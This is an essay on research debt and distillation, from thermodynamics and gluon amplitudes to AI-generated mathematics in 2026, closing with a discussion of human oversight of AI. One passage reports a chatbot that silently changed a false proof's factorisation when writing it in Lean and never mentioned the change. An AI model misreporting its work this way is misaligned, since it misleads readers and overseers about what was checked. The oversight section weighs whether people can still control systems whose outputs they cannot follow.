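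Their main argument is that explaining an idea takes the same amount of work however many people read the explanation, but every reader has to work to understand it. Suppose 1,000 people each spend 10 hours on a difficult paper. If its author spends another 200 hours improving it, and each reader then needs only 6 hours, the readers save 4,000 hours in total. The author gets none of that time back, so she has little reason to do the extra work unless somebody rewards her.

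According to Olah and Carter, hardly anybody distills research. They think many people would like to, but the work offers no career path and few places to learn it, and other researchers don't regard it as a real contribution. It is also difficult, because a good explanation often transforms the idea, which can take as much effort and insight as the original discovery. A university therefore can't hand the job to people who don't know the field. The histories of thermodynamics and quantum physics support this, since Clapeyron, Born and Dirac were all capable researchers.

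Some researchers may benefit from being hard to follow. In Scientific American's *The Simple Truth about Physics*, the astrophysicist Avi Loeb recalls a junior colleague who asked whether they should make a model more complex so their explanation of the data wouldn't look trivial. Another told him that the fashion in his field was to show skill by writing papers that could run to hundreds of pages. Wood suspects that experts have an incentive to make easy problems look hard. Olah and Carter accept that such incentives exist but doubt they are the main cause. None of these writers has measured the problem, so their disagreement rests on personal experience. Olah and Carter published their essay in *Distill*, an online journal meant to give some recognition to the work of explaining research clearly. The journal paused publication in 2021.

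Distillation saves less time in a small field. If the difficult paper has only 30 readers, the same 200 hours of rewriting save them 120 hours, a net loss of 80 hours for the community. Quantum mechanics had thousands of students after the Second World War, and textbook authors competed to teach them. As researchers specialise more, each result has fewer readers, so more results may stay in the form their discoverers first published, even if a simpler form exists.

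### From 220 diagrams to one line

In a more recent example, from particle physics, a change of variables shortened a result enormously. It replaced a method that had itself been a simplification, the diagrams Richard Feynman introduced in the late 1940s to organise long calculations about electrons and light. Kaiser, quoted by Wood, says the diagrams let theorists calculate things that many had barely dreamed possible before the war. Julian Schwinger, who had invented a rival method, said disdainfully that they had "brought computation to the masses".

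A Feynman diagram shows one way particles might interact. Lines stand for particles, and points where lines meet stand for interactions. Each diagram corresponds to a formula that contains the particles' energies and momenta. Physicists add the formulas for every possible diagram to find the amplitude for a collision, then square the amplitude's size to get the probability.

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds quarks together, and they also interact with each other. Their lines can meet in threes or in fours. If two gluons collide and two come out, there are four diagrams. All four lines can meet at one point, or they can meet in two pairs that a fifth line connects, and there are three ways to form the pairs. With five gluons there are 15 diagrams in which lines meet only in threes and 10 with a meeting of four, which makes 25. These counts leave out diagrams with closed loops, which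 give corrections. *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1* (2022) lists how quickly the numbers grow:

| Gluons, incoming and outgoing | Diagrams without loops |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 220 |
| 7 | 2,485 |
| 8 | 34,300 |
| 9 | 559,405 |
| 10 | 10,525,900 |

In 1985 Stephen Parke and Tomasz Taylor, at Fermilab, calculated what happens when two gluons collide and produce four. Experimenters needed the answer because such collisions can look like signs of new particles. The problem involved 220 diagrams and thousands of terms. Parke and Taylor used some of the world's best supercomputers and a trick that relates gluons to simpler particles, and their final formula was eight pages long. *Quantum Field Theory and the Analytic S-Matrix* (Bourjaily, 2011) reproduces parts of their paper. At the end of the paper, they wrote that they hoped to find a simpler form that would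 also be "a theorist's delight".

They found one within about six months. Gluons spin around their direction of motion in one of two senses, which physicists call plus and minus. (For an incoming gluon, they swap the two labels.) If gluons j and k are minus and all the others are plus, the amplitude for n gluons is, in modern notation,

A = ⟨jk⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩ ··· ⟨n1⟩)

For six gluons the denominator has six brackets. Each bracket is a complex number that depends on two of the gluons. If their energies are E₁ and E₂ and the angle between their directions is θ, the squared size of ⟨12⟩ is

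2E₁E₂(1 − cos θ)

Four gluons are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose gluons 1 and 2 are the minus ones and collide head-on with one unit of energy each, so the squared size of ⟨12⟩ is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Gluons 3 and 4 fly apart in opposite directions, so the squared size of ⟨34⟩ is also 4. If they come out at right angles to the first two, the squared sizes of ⟨23⟩ and ⟨41⟩ are 2 each. Leaving out a factor for the strength of the force, the squared size of the amplitude is then 4⁴ / (4 × 2 × 4 × 2) = 4. If gluon 3 comes out at 60 degrees to gluon 2, the squared sizes of ⟨23⟩ and ⟨41⟩ are 1 each, and the result rises to 16.

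A physicist can also see from the formula, without calculating, that the amplitude becomes very large when two neighbouring gluons in the list travel in almost the same direction, because one of the brackets in the denominator is then close to zero. This is the kind of qualitative consequence that de Regt's test requires, and it would have been hard to see in the eight-page version.

The claim that the formula replaced 220 diagrams with one line needs some qualification. According to the 1986 paper's abstract, included in *Amplitudes in Gauge Theories* (Parke, 2018), the formula gave the square of the amplitude, and only to leading order in the number of colours, the charges that gluons carry. The modern formula is for a single ordering of the gluons, so the full amplitude for six gluons is a sum of 120 such terms, one for each ordering around a circle, with weights that depend on the gluons'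 colours. Parke and Taylor also guessed their formula, and other physicists proved it soon afterwards.

The formula also doesn't cover every case. Each of the six gluons can be plus or minus, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) explains that the amplitude is zero for almost all momenta if all the gluons are alike or only one differs, which accounts for 14 of the 64. Parke and Taylor's formula covers the 15 combinations with two minus gluons, and its mirror image covers the 15 with two plus. The remaining 20 have three of each, and the usual formulas for them are longer.

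A one-line formula covers all 64 cases, but it doesn't save much work. Roiban, Spradlin and Volovich tested it on the cases with three of each in *On the Tree-Level S-Matrix of Yang-Mills Theory*. The formula is written as an integral, but evaluating it means solving a set of polynomial equations, which in these cases have 14 unknowns and four solutions. A fast computer took only a few seconds, and the results agreed with earlier ones. But Roiban and colleagues could not prove the agreement on paper, and they called the intermediate formulas extremely lengthy.

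### Why the short form exists

The diagrams are much more complicated than the result because they contain many parts with no physical meaning. A gluon is either plus or minus, but the formulas describe this with four numbers, called its polarization, and infinitely many sets of these numbers describe the same gluon. Physicists call this gauge freedom. According to *An Introduction to On-shell Recursion Relations* (2011), the value of a single diagram usually depends on which set a physicist picks. The sum of all the diagrams doesn't depend on that choice, so the parts that do must cancel.

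Something similar happens when a builder measures a table by its height above sea level. If the top is at 413.05 metres and the floor at 412.30, the table is 0.75 metres high, and it would be the same height at any elevation. *Calculational Techniques in Particle Theory* (2021) reports that the intermediate steps of such calculations are often orders of magnitude more complex than the final result. It attributes this to gauge freedom and to the diagrams' virtual particles, which don't obey the usual relation between energy and momentum and are never detected.

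A good choice of polarizations can remove most of the work. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, explain the usual argument that the amplitude is zero if only one gluon is minus. In every term, each polarization must pair with another polarization or with a momentum, and a pair at right angles makes the whole term zero. With one minus gluon, a physicist can choose polarizations that are all at right angles to each other. For six gluons, each of the six polarizations then needs a momentum to pair with, but a diagram without loops supplies at most four. Every term is therefore zero, and nobody has to calculate any of the 220 diagrams. With two minus gluons, some pairs of polarizations are not at right angles, so the amplitude is no longer zero, but most terms still are.

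This argument fails if the momenta line up in a special way, which requires complex numbers or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. Guevara and colleagues showed that the amplitude can be nonzero in that case. Their general expression for six gluons has 32 terms, but for one class of momenta they give a short formula for any number of gluons, which an AI model first conjectured.

The brackets in Parke and Taylor's formula help for a related reason. They refer only to real gluons and automatically satisfy the condition that gluons have no mass, so less has to cancel in the calculation. Physicists made a similar change when they went from tracking heat, which depends on how a system reaches its state, to tracking entropy, which depends only on the state itself. In both cases, they could simplify the description because it contained something superfluous.

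### Past simplifications as evidence

Some physicists take results like Parke and Taylor's as a sign that more simplifications will follow. *The Parke-Taylor Amplitudes* (2013), a physicist's blog post, says that such a simplification almost always means there is a deeper principle that nobody yet understands. Guevara and colleagues likewise think the cancellations show that the present understanding of the quantum laws is "seriously incomplete". This expectation has helped the field. In 2009 Cristian Vergu needed eleven pages to write the formula for corrections from two-loop diagrams in a more symmetrical relative of the gluon theory. By 2011, Bourjaily and his collaborators had extended Parke and Taylor's result to include corrections with up to three loops.

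Thermodynamics and quantum mechanics are a biased sample for the optimists' argument that physicists will simplify their future theories because they simplified their past ones. People choose these two as examples after seeing how well they turned out. Suppose physicists had proposed a hundred difficult theories, simplified thirty and given up on the rest. The textbooks would contain only the thirty, and anyone who studied only textbooks would conclude that physicists always succeed. One real example of work that students no longer see is the calculation of electron orbits in helium, which nobody ever found an easy way to do. But the theory behind it was wrong, so students lost little when physicists abandoned it.

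Both theories also had their first successes with systems that can be described by a few variables. A kilogram of steam in a boiler contains over 10²⁵ molecules, but an engineer can describe it by its temperature and pressure because the molecules are identical and their individual motions average out. A hydrogen atom has only one electron. By contrast, a human cell has about 20,000 genes for making proteins, and there are some 200 million possible pairs of these genes. The two genes in most pairs probably have little to do with each other, but a biologist can't find the important pairs by averaging, since the proteins do different jobs. The success of thermodynamics is therefore weak evidence that biology will have an equally short theory.

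### Data with no short description

We can show by counting that most possible data are as hard to shorten as a list of coin tosses. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different strings of 20 zeros and ones. To shorten one of them by more than 10 bits, we need a description of at most 9 bits, and there are only 1,023 of those, including the empty one. Each description can stand for only one string, so any code shortens fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings by that much. The same limit applies to longer strings. If nature's data were like a string picked at random, scientists would almost never find a theory much shorter than the data.

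Scientists do find such theories, as Newton did for the planets, which would be practically impossible if the data were random. The counting argument is about all possible strings, while scientists study the ones that nature produces. Their successes show that there are patterns where people have found them, but not how much pattern is left in the data that nobody has managed to compress.

Failing to find a shorter description doesn't show that none exists either. Mathematicians have proved that no computer program can find the shortest description of every string of symbols. A person who has worked on a complicated theory for years may have missed a simple version, or there may be none, and no procedure can determine which is true in every case.

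John D. Cook, in *Maybe Copernicus isn't coming*, warns against assuming from the story of Copernicus that someone who steps back can always replace a complicated theory with a simple one. Cook says Copernicus's model was simpler than its rivals but less accurate, though other accounts rate them about equally accurate. He adds that the circles earlier astronomers used were not needlessly complex for anyone who had to put the Earth at the centre. If no simpler model exists, time spent looking for one is wasted. Even if one does exist, people may find it sooner by continuing with the complicated method.

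Parke and Taylor illustrate Cook's last point, since they found their short formula only after the long calculation. Cook also mentions a video about two imaginary problem solvers, Alice and Bob. Teachers would prefer Alice's elegant solution, but only Bob's laborious calculation uses a method known to work for other problems. Feynman diagrams are like Bob's method. They are slow, but they work for every pattern of plus and minus gluons, for other particles and for diagrams with loops, so students still have to learn them alongside the short formula.

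### A proof that stayed long

Mathematicians have struggled for half a century to simplify the proof of the four-colour theorem. The proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. If one of its countries had only three neighbours, we could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour that none of its neighbours has. The original map would then need only four colours, so the smallest map that needs five can't contain such a country.

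In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken extended this reasoning to a list of nearly 1,500 arrangements of countries. They proved that any smallest exception would have to contain at least one arrangement on the list, and used a computer to check that a smallest exception cannot contain any of them, so no exception exists. In 1997 Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a proof with a list of only 633, but they still relied on a computer to check it. Nobody has yet found a proof that people can comfortably check by hand.

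The shorter list is an improvement, and mathematicians understand why the method works, but they still lack a brief reason why four colours are always enough. There may be one, but past cases don't show how long it would take to find. Clausius named entropy 41 years after Carnot's book, Dirac's textbook came out five years after Heisenberg's paper, and Parke and Taylor needed months. Even if every theory eventually had a simple version, the research debt would keep growing if scientists produced new results faster than anybody distilled the old ones.

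### Choosing questions that have short answers

Scientists can often avoid a long answer by asking a different question. The proof that five colours are enough for any map takes about a page, so a mathematician who could accept a fifth colour would not need the computer proof for four. Physicists ask for the pressure of a gas instead of the path of each molecule. Researchers on scattering also spend much of their time on the symmetrical theory that Vergu studied. *The SAGEX Review on Scattering Amplitudes, Chapter 1* notes that people often call this theory the "hydrogen atom" of the subject. If physicists keep choosing their questions this way, they will probably keep finding theories that students can learn.

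But this freedom also helps explain why the record of physics looks so good. Other people have less freedom to choose their questions. A doctor has to treat the disease her patient has, and a town needs a flood forecast for its own river. They may be able to ignore some details, but they can't swap the question for one with a simpler answer. The histories of thermodynamics and quantum mechanics are much weaker grounds for optimism about problems like these.

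## Scientific results produced by AI

When Rayleigh could not follow Gibbs's work, he could write to him and ask for a longer version. AI systems now produce some results that no person derived, and two papers from 2026 discuss whether people will still be able to understand the resulting science.

### The comparison with chess engines

Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares AI-made theories to the moves of chess engines. The best engines play better than any human, but even the strongest grandmasters can't always explain why an engine chooses a move. They trust the move because the engine wins. Jeannot fears that scientists will likewise end up with very accurate predictions that nobody understands. This would hinder research, because scientists use their understanding of a theory to find its errors, form new hypotheses by analogy and connect it with other subjects.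 They might come to need AI to explain theories as well as to produce them.

Jeannot considers the objection that theories have always been technical. He replies that no human would have derived an AI-made theory or chosen its concepts. But almost nobody who uses quantum mechanics derived it or chose its concepts either. People can use it because it has a form they can learn, and an AI-made theory might or might not have one.

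The chess comparison fits some AI systems better than others. A chess engine gives a move and a score but no reasons, much as AlphaFold gives a protein's shape without explaining it. In some chess positions, there may be no short explanation. Computers have worked out all endgames with up to seven pieces, and the longest forced wins take more than 500 moves, many of which look pointless to experts. A mathematical proof, by contrast, has to contain its reasons. Readers can examine every step, even if the proof as a whole is too long or badly written for anyone to follow.

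Even in chess, people can sometimes learn what the machine has found. Lisa Schut and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, for concepts that did not seem to appear in human games. They kept the concepts that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions. Four players are a very small sample, and a player who finds more of AlphaZero's moves may still be unable to explain the concept behind them. But the result suggests that weaker players can learn at least some of what a stronger player knows.

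Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, expects the difficulty to come from future systems whose abilities differ in kind from today's. Their hypotheses might be right but look implausible or even hallucinatory to scientists. He compares this to Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance, which biologists ignored because the laws did not fit the ideas of the time. But schools now teach Mendel's laws, so the example is better evidence for a delay in understanding than for a permanent limit. Jedlička also cites experiments in which AI systems reason with abstract symbols or communicate in codes unlike human language. These experiments concern how the systems process information, but a system that works in an unfamiliar code could still produce a theory that people can understand.

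Jedlička himself says that AI has not yet made a discovery that changed the basic ideas of a science, and that its greatest successes have been answers to specific problems within existing theories. Neither paper gives an example of an AI-made theory that humans have tried and failed to understand. The available evidence is about smaller results, such as designs, formulas and proofs.

### Experiments designed by a program

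The physicist Mario Krenn and his colleagues wrote a program called Melvin in the 2010s to design experiments in quantum optics. It combined lasers, crystals, mirrors and other components, and calculated whether each arrangement would produce the entangled state they wanted. Some of its designs worked in ways the physicists had not expected. When they analysed one, they found that it made the paths of photons from different crystals overlap, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. They developed this into a general method for creating entanglement, which physicists can now apply without the program.

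Krenn later used a similar search to design gravitational-wave detectors, which measure tiny changes in length with laser light. With Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari, he published a collection of designs that outperform the planned next generation of detectors in simulations. Each design is a complete list of components and settings, so engineers can calculate exactly what it would do. The list doesn't explain why the design performs so well, and the collection is public so that other physicists can work on that question.

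In their 2022 paper, Krenn and colleagues distinguished three ways in which AI can contribute to understanding. It can act as a microscope, showing people something they could not otherwise observe. It can give them a surprising solution to learn from, as Melvin did. Or it can understand something itself and teach it to them. Krenn and colleagues set two conditions for this third role. The system must meet de Regt's test and use the consequences it recognises in a new context, and it must be able to pass its understanding on to a human expert. In their proposed test, a referee questions both the teacher and the student, and must be unable to tell from the quality of the explanations whether the teacher is a human or a machine.

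Melvin meets neither condition. It supplied the design, and people had to find the idea in it.

### A formula for gluons

In the gluon calculation from February 2026, AI contributed more of the idea. Guevara and colleagues wanted to shorten their 32-term expression for a six-gluon amplitude that is usually zero, so they looked at the special case in which one incoming gluon decays into all the others. According to Jedlička, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro helped simplify the expressions. Guevara and colleagues credit the model with conjecturing a general formula from the cases with few gluons. Another OpenAI model found a proof, and the physicists checked the solution by hand.

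For n gluons, the amplitude is a product of n − 2 factors, apart from parts that are the same for every case. Each factor is half the sum of two signs, each +1 or −1 depending on the momenta, so it can only be 1, 0 or −1. Six gluons give four factors. If the pairs of signs are (+, +), (−, −), (+, +) and (+, +), the product is 1 × (−1) × 1 × 1 = −1. If the signs in any pair differ, the product is zero. A physicist can therefore see, without a detailed calculation, that the amplitude stays constant as the momenta vary and jumps only where one of the signs changes. This makes the formula intelligible by de Regt's test, unlike the 32 terms.

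People can follow the proof too. The usual method builds the amplitude for many gluons from smaller groups. In this special case, the outgoing gluons all have positive energy, so every group of two or more contributes zero. One term remains, and a few lines of algebra turn it into the formula.

Two of the paper's five authors work at OpenAI, so outsiders have to rely partly on the company's account of what its models did, but anyone with the training can check the formula itself. A later paper, *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), covers gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, and reduces an expression with 44 terms to a product of three short factors in one region. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) discusses nonzero amplitudes of this kind and explains why they normally vanish. Guevara and colleagues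 say that the role of these amplitudes in the wider theory is still not understood, and suspect that an even simpler expression may exist.

### Proofs that people went on to explain

Mathematicians have had the most practice with AI-made results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. For example, nine points in a square grid have 12 pairs that are exactly one grid space apart. Erdős knew of larger grids in which one distance occurs more often per point, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The model found arrangements that do, and Jeannot says it used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), nine mathematicians then verified and explained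 the argument.

A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July. The conjecture is about maps made of polynomials, such as the one that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map, which takes (x, y) to (x − y², y), undoes it. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map always undoes the original. A single map that meets this condition but that no polynomial map undoes is enough to refute it. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that mathematicians verified the counterexample within a day using Isabelle, a program that checks proofs, and that the mathematician Terence Tao explained it.

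Engel wrote a self-contained exposition of an August result about the six-dimensional sphere. That August, OpenAI also published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The model generated the arguments, and OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts.

In these cases, people soon understood results that no human had derived. But most of the problems were famous, and there were few enough for leading mathematicians to give each one some attention.

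### What a proof checker certifies

People can verify that a result is correct without understanding why it is. Mathematicians increasingly leave verification to programs such as Isabelle and Lean. In Lean, they write definitions, theorems and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

A small example is the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number n is even if there is some number r for which n = r + r. If a = r + r and b = s + s, the proof has to supply a number t for which a + b = t + t. It supplies t = r + s, and then has to show that

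(r + r) + (s + s) = (r + s) + (r + s)

This follows from rules for rearranging sums, which other people have already proved in Lean. Lean's kernel, a small central program, checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or earlier theorems. A step that doesn't follow will fail the check, whether it comes from a professor or an unreliable AI system. A finished proof must not contain additional axioms or the keyword "sorry", which people can use to fill a gap in a proof.

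A proof that passes Lean's check is very unlikely to contain the kind of slip that a referee might miss. But the check applies only to the theorem as written in the code, and people still have to confirm that this is the theorem they meant. Lean's definitions can differ from what a reader expects. For instance, dividing 1 by 0 gives 0, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers, which can't be negative. A theorem that looks right could therefore cover some cases in an unintended way.

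A second gap opens when an AI system also writes an ordinary paper to go with the code, because the proof in the paper may differ from the one in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a false proof that factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and the code passed Lean's check. The Lean proof is valid, but the original argument is still wrong.

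In another example, the written proof and the Lean proof are both valid but differ. The theorem is that a certain sum computed from a symmetric table of numbers, such as one with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1), can't be negative. The written proof first changes the axes so that only the diagonal entries, 3 and −1, are nonzero, then adds their squares to get 9 + 1 = 10. The Lean proof skips this step and adds the squares of the original entries to get 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. The written version would mislead a reader who wants to know what the computer has checked.

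Bastounis and colleagues found the same problem in a much more important result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it can, at least if an outside force acts on the fluid, together with about 230,000 lines of Lean code. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest theorem in the code needs five because its proof sums a different series. Another estimate has a different form and a different proof in the code than in the paper.

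These mismatches do not show that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) adds that OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who studies the paper to learn why fluids can break down may spend months on an argument that neither a person nor a computer has fully checked. Reading the 230,000 lines of code instead would take her about 640 hours at ten seconds per line.

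Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve that problem in every case. Their claim is about all possible texts, so people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as Bastounis and colleagues did, and AI can help. When they asked ChatGPT about a lemma they doubted, it found the missing derivative in less than four minutes.

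### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing with ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with versions in Lean. OpenAI warned that some results without a Lean version could contain issues, and promised to fix them quickly.

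The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The three were among those without Lean proofs, as the blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), which is what one would expect if formal checking works. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science. If each family has one main result, that leaves more than 200 that people have to check by reading.

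One spectacular claim concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the function is never zero where the real part of its input is greater than 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the manuscripts include a proof of this for real parts above 7/8. Earlier results had ruled out zeros only in a region that gets thinner and thinner. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich, quoted by thezvi, thought that a human who had done this would certainly win a Fields Medal. But the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

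Even specialists have found the manuscripts difficult to read. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior colleague of its writer who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, it would have gone "straight into the bin". Readers also can't question the model that wrote it, as they could a human author, because OpenAI has not released the model. The company has published shortened summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the 372 families.

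Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice* reports that Tao shared a statement from the Association for Human Mathematics about OpenAI's release of full or partial solutions to 372 mathematical problems. The group called the release a show of power, not scholarship, and asked researchers to stop collaborating with OpenAI and return to a science centred on human understanding. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, leading mathematicians complained that AI laboratories had flooded the field with nearly impenetrable papers. According to Hindustan Times, Kevin Buzzard, an expert on Lean at Imperial College London, said the laboratories were doing only part of the job.

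They also complained about a proof OpenAI had announced three days earlier, that Yang–Mills theory, which includes the theory of gluons, has a sound mathematical foundation. OpenAI is keeping the 1,147-page proof private, and the committee of five physicists deciding what to do with it wants to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it. That may spare other people from studying a faulty proof, but until it is released, only a handful of people can start to explain it.

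None of this shows that the results are beyond human understanding. Early readers of Gibbs and Heisenberg reported similar difficulties, and most of these papers are only weeks old. An obscure paper by an AI system might be easier to improve than one by Gibbs, since nobody has to respect the author's wishes. But keeping up with AI papers may be harder, because chemists had more than a decade to understand a single memoir by Gibbs.

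### The queue of undigested results

Suppose a specialist needs 100 hours to understand one of the 372 families well enough to explain it to colleagues. Working through all of them would take 37,200 hours, or about 20 years for one person working full time. Mathematics has enough specialists to share the work, but they have other research to do, and OpenAI's model could produce another collection of the same size long before they finish. The number of results waiting to be understood would then grow, even if specialists could understand every one of them given enough time.

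Proof checkers can reduce one part of the delay. A mathematician who knows that a theorem is correct can study the ideas without searching for errors, provided the paper describes the proof that the computer checked. She can also use the theorem in her own work without understanding it, as psychologists do with statistical tests. This makes explaining the proof less urgent, so correct results may go unexplained for longer.

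AI can also do some of the explaining. If an expert could correct an AI-written draft in 50 hours and it saved 30 readers 4 hours each, the net gain would be 70 hours. Rewriting the paper by hand in 200 hours would instead bring a net loss of 80 hours. AI drafts could therefore make it worthwhile to explain results that have few readers, but nobody has measured how much time such drafts save. AI is also not yet a dependable judge of these papers. The Information Age article reports that ChatGPT, when asked about one of the high-profile results, described it as "a serious hallucination". Only an expert could tell whether the error was in the proof or in ChatGPT's verdict.

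People have begun to work through the backlog of results. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) covers 38 of the 372 families and picks out the lemmas, constructions and methods that look new, so that readers can follow a paper without first reconstructing every argument. Xie leaves later work to establish whether these ideas are valid, original and reusable. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on the major results, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes its commitment to better exposition in future releases.

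On the evidence from 2026, AI has produced some individual results sooner, such as the gluon formula, but has also greatly increased the backlog of results that people don't yet understand. The backlog has grown since October. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* lists a heavily AI-assisted proof from November that fluids can break down even without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. This imbalance may not last, because laboratories could spend as much computing time explaining proofs as finding them. People edited one paper in OpenAI's release, on the zeta function, to make it more readable.

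Jeannot describes a slower effect that better exposition would not fix. Doctoral students learn to judge and explain results by working on their own problems for several years. If an AI system can solve such a problem in hours, universities may train fewer students, and eventually fewer people would be able to judge and explain the results in the queue.

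## What this implies for human oversight

The backlog of unexplained results matters beyond mathematics, because people who can't follow what an AI system produces may also be unable to control it. Oversight is people's ability to judge what a system does or produces, and to correct or stop it. The pessimistic argument about oversight runs as follows:

1. People can oversee a system only if they understand it and its outputs.
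2. AI systems and their outputs are becoming too complex for people to understand.
3. So people will lose the ability to oversee AI systems.

So far, the evidence for the second premise mostly shows a shortage of time and clear explanations. The first premise may seem obvious, but it needs defending because "understand" is as vague here as it is in discussions of physics. The argument works only if overseers need the same kind of understanding that they are losing.

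### Whether overseers need complete explanations

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents a strong version of the second premise in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any person, will make some decisions for which no explanation is both "100% accurate" and comprehensible. He also argues that even if the system gave a fully accurate explanation, for some decisions no human could completely understand it.

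His example is an AI system that decides mortgage applications using 100 facts about each applicant. A full explanation would list all 100 facts and every weight in the neural network that combines them, which would be useless to the applicant. A short explanation might mention only her income and debts, but it would be inaccurate, because the system also used the other 98 facts and might have decided differently without them.

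Some of Yampolskiy's arguments are better than others. In one, he treats an explanation as a compressed copy of the model and points out that some strings of symbols can't be compressed without loss. As with scientific data, this limit need not apply where there are patterns, and a system that predicts repayments well must have found some. In another, he matches the system's decisions with statements about whole numbers, some of which are true but have no proof. He admits that the matching need not preserve what the decisions mean, so we can learn little from it about mortgage decisions.

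His argument from length is more convincing. A chess program can justify giving up its queen by showing that it can force checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, the full justification covers 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences of moves. Each sequence is easy to follow, but nobody could take in all of them.

However, people rarely understand anything well enough to meet Yampolskiy's definitions. A completely accurate account of the steam in a boiler would have to follow every molecule, but an engineer who knows the pressure, the water level and the strength of the iron can run the boiler. Yampolskiy notes that people are "black boxes" too, and that they often make up reasons for their decisions afterwards. Banks still supervise their loan officers by comparing their decisions and checking which loans customers repay.

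What an overseer needs to know about the mortgage system likewise depends on her question. If she suspects that it discriminates against one district, she can change only the district on 1,000 old applications and count how many decisions change. If 80 change, she has found a problem without understanding the network. If none change, the system may still discriminate through facts correlated with district, such as the applicant's school, so she would have to test those too. She can also compare the system's forecasts with results, without knowing how it made them. If it forecast that 2% of borrowers would default and 6% do, its forecasts are unreliable.

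These checks work because the overseer can easily repeat the decisions and see the results within a few years. They help much less when nobody can undo an action or when the effects of advice take decades to appear. Yampolskiy also warns that people who get used to accepting answers without explanations would not notice if the answers became wrong or manipulative, and would not know what to repair after a failure. This is a good reason to want some explanations, but it does not show that oversight fails without complete ones.

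### Steam boilers before thermodynamics

Leveson (1994) pointed out in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* that there were potentially dangerous new technologies before computers. Steam boilers are a useful comparison because governments regulated them while physicists were still working out the theory of heat.

Steamboats spread across the United States before anyone knew why their boilers exploded. In 1824, the year Carnot published his book, the boiler of the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) lists the suspected causes, including a build-up of explosive gas, cold water flashing into steam on hot iron, and lightning that set off the gas.

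After the steamboat *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis in 1830, the US Treasury paid the Franklin Institute to investigate. Between 1831 and 1836, a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran experiments and blew up test boilers in a quarry. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes the results. Water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. A boiler could explode without a sudden rise in pressure. Injecting water into a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people believed the opposite. Joule had not yet measured how much heat a given amount of work produces, but the team could reject wrong explanations by testing them.

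In 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati, Congress passed a law that drew on these results. The law required inspections twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria. Their only pay was the $5 that a boat's owner gave them for each inspection, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could not tell whether a boiler would hold just by looking at it.

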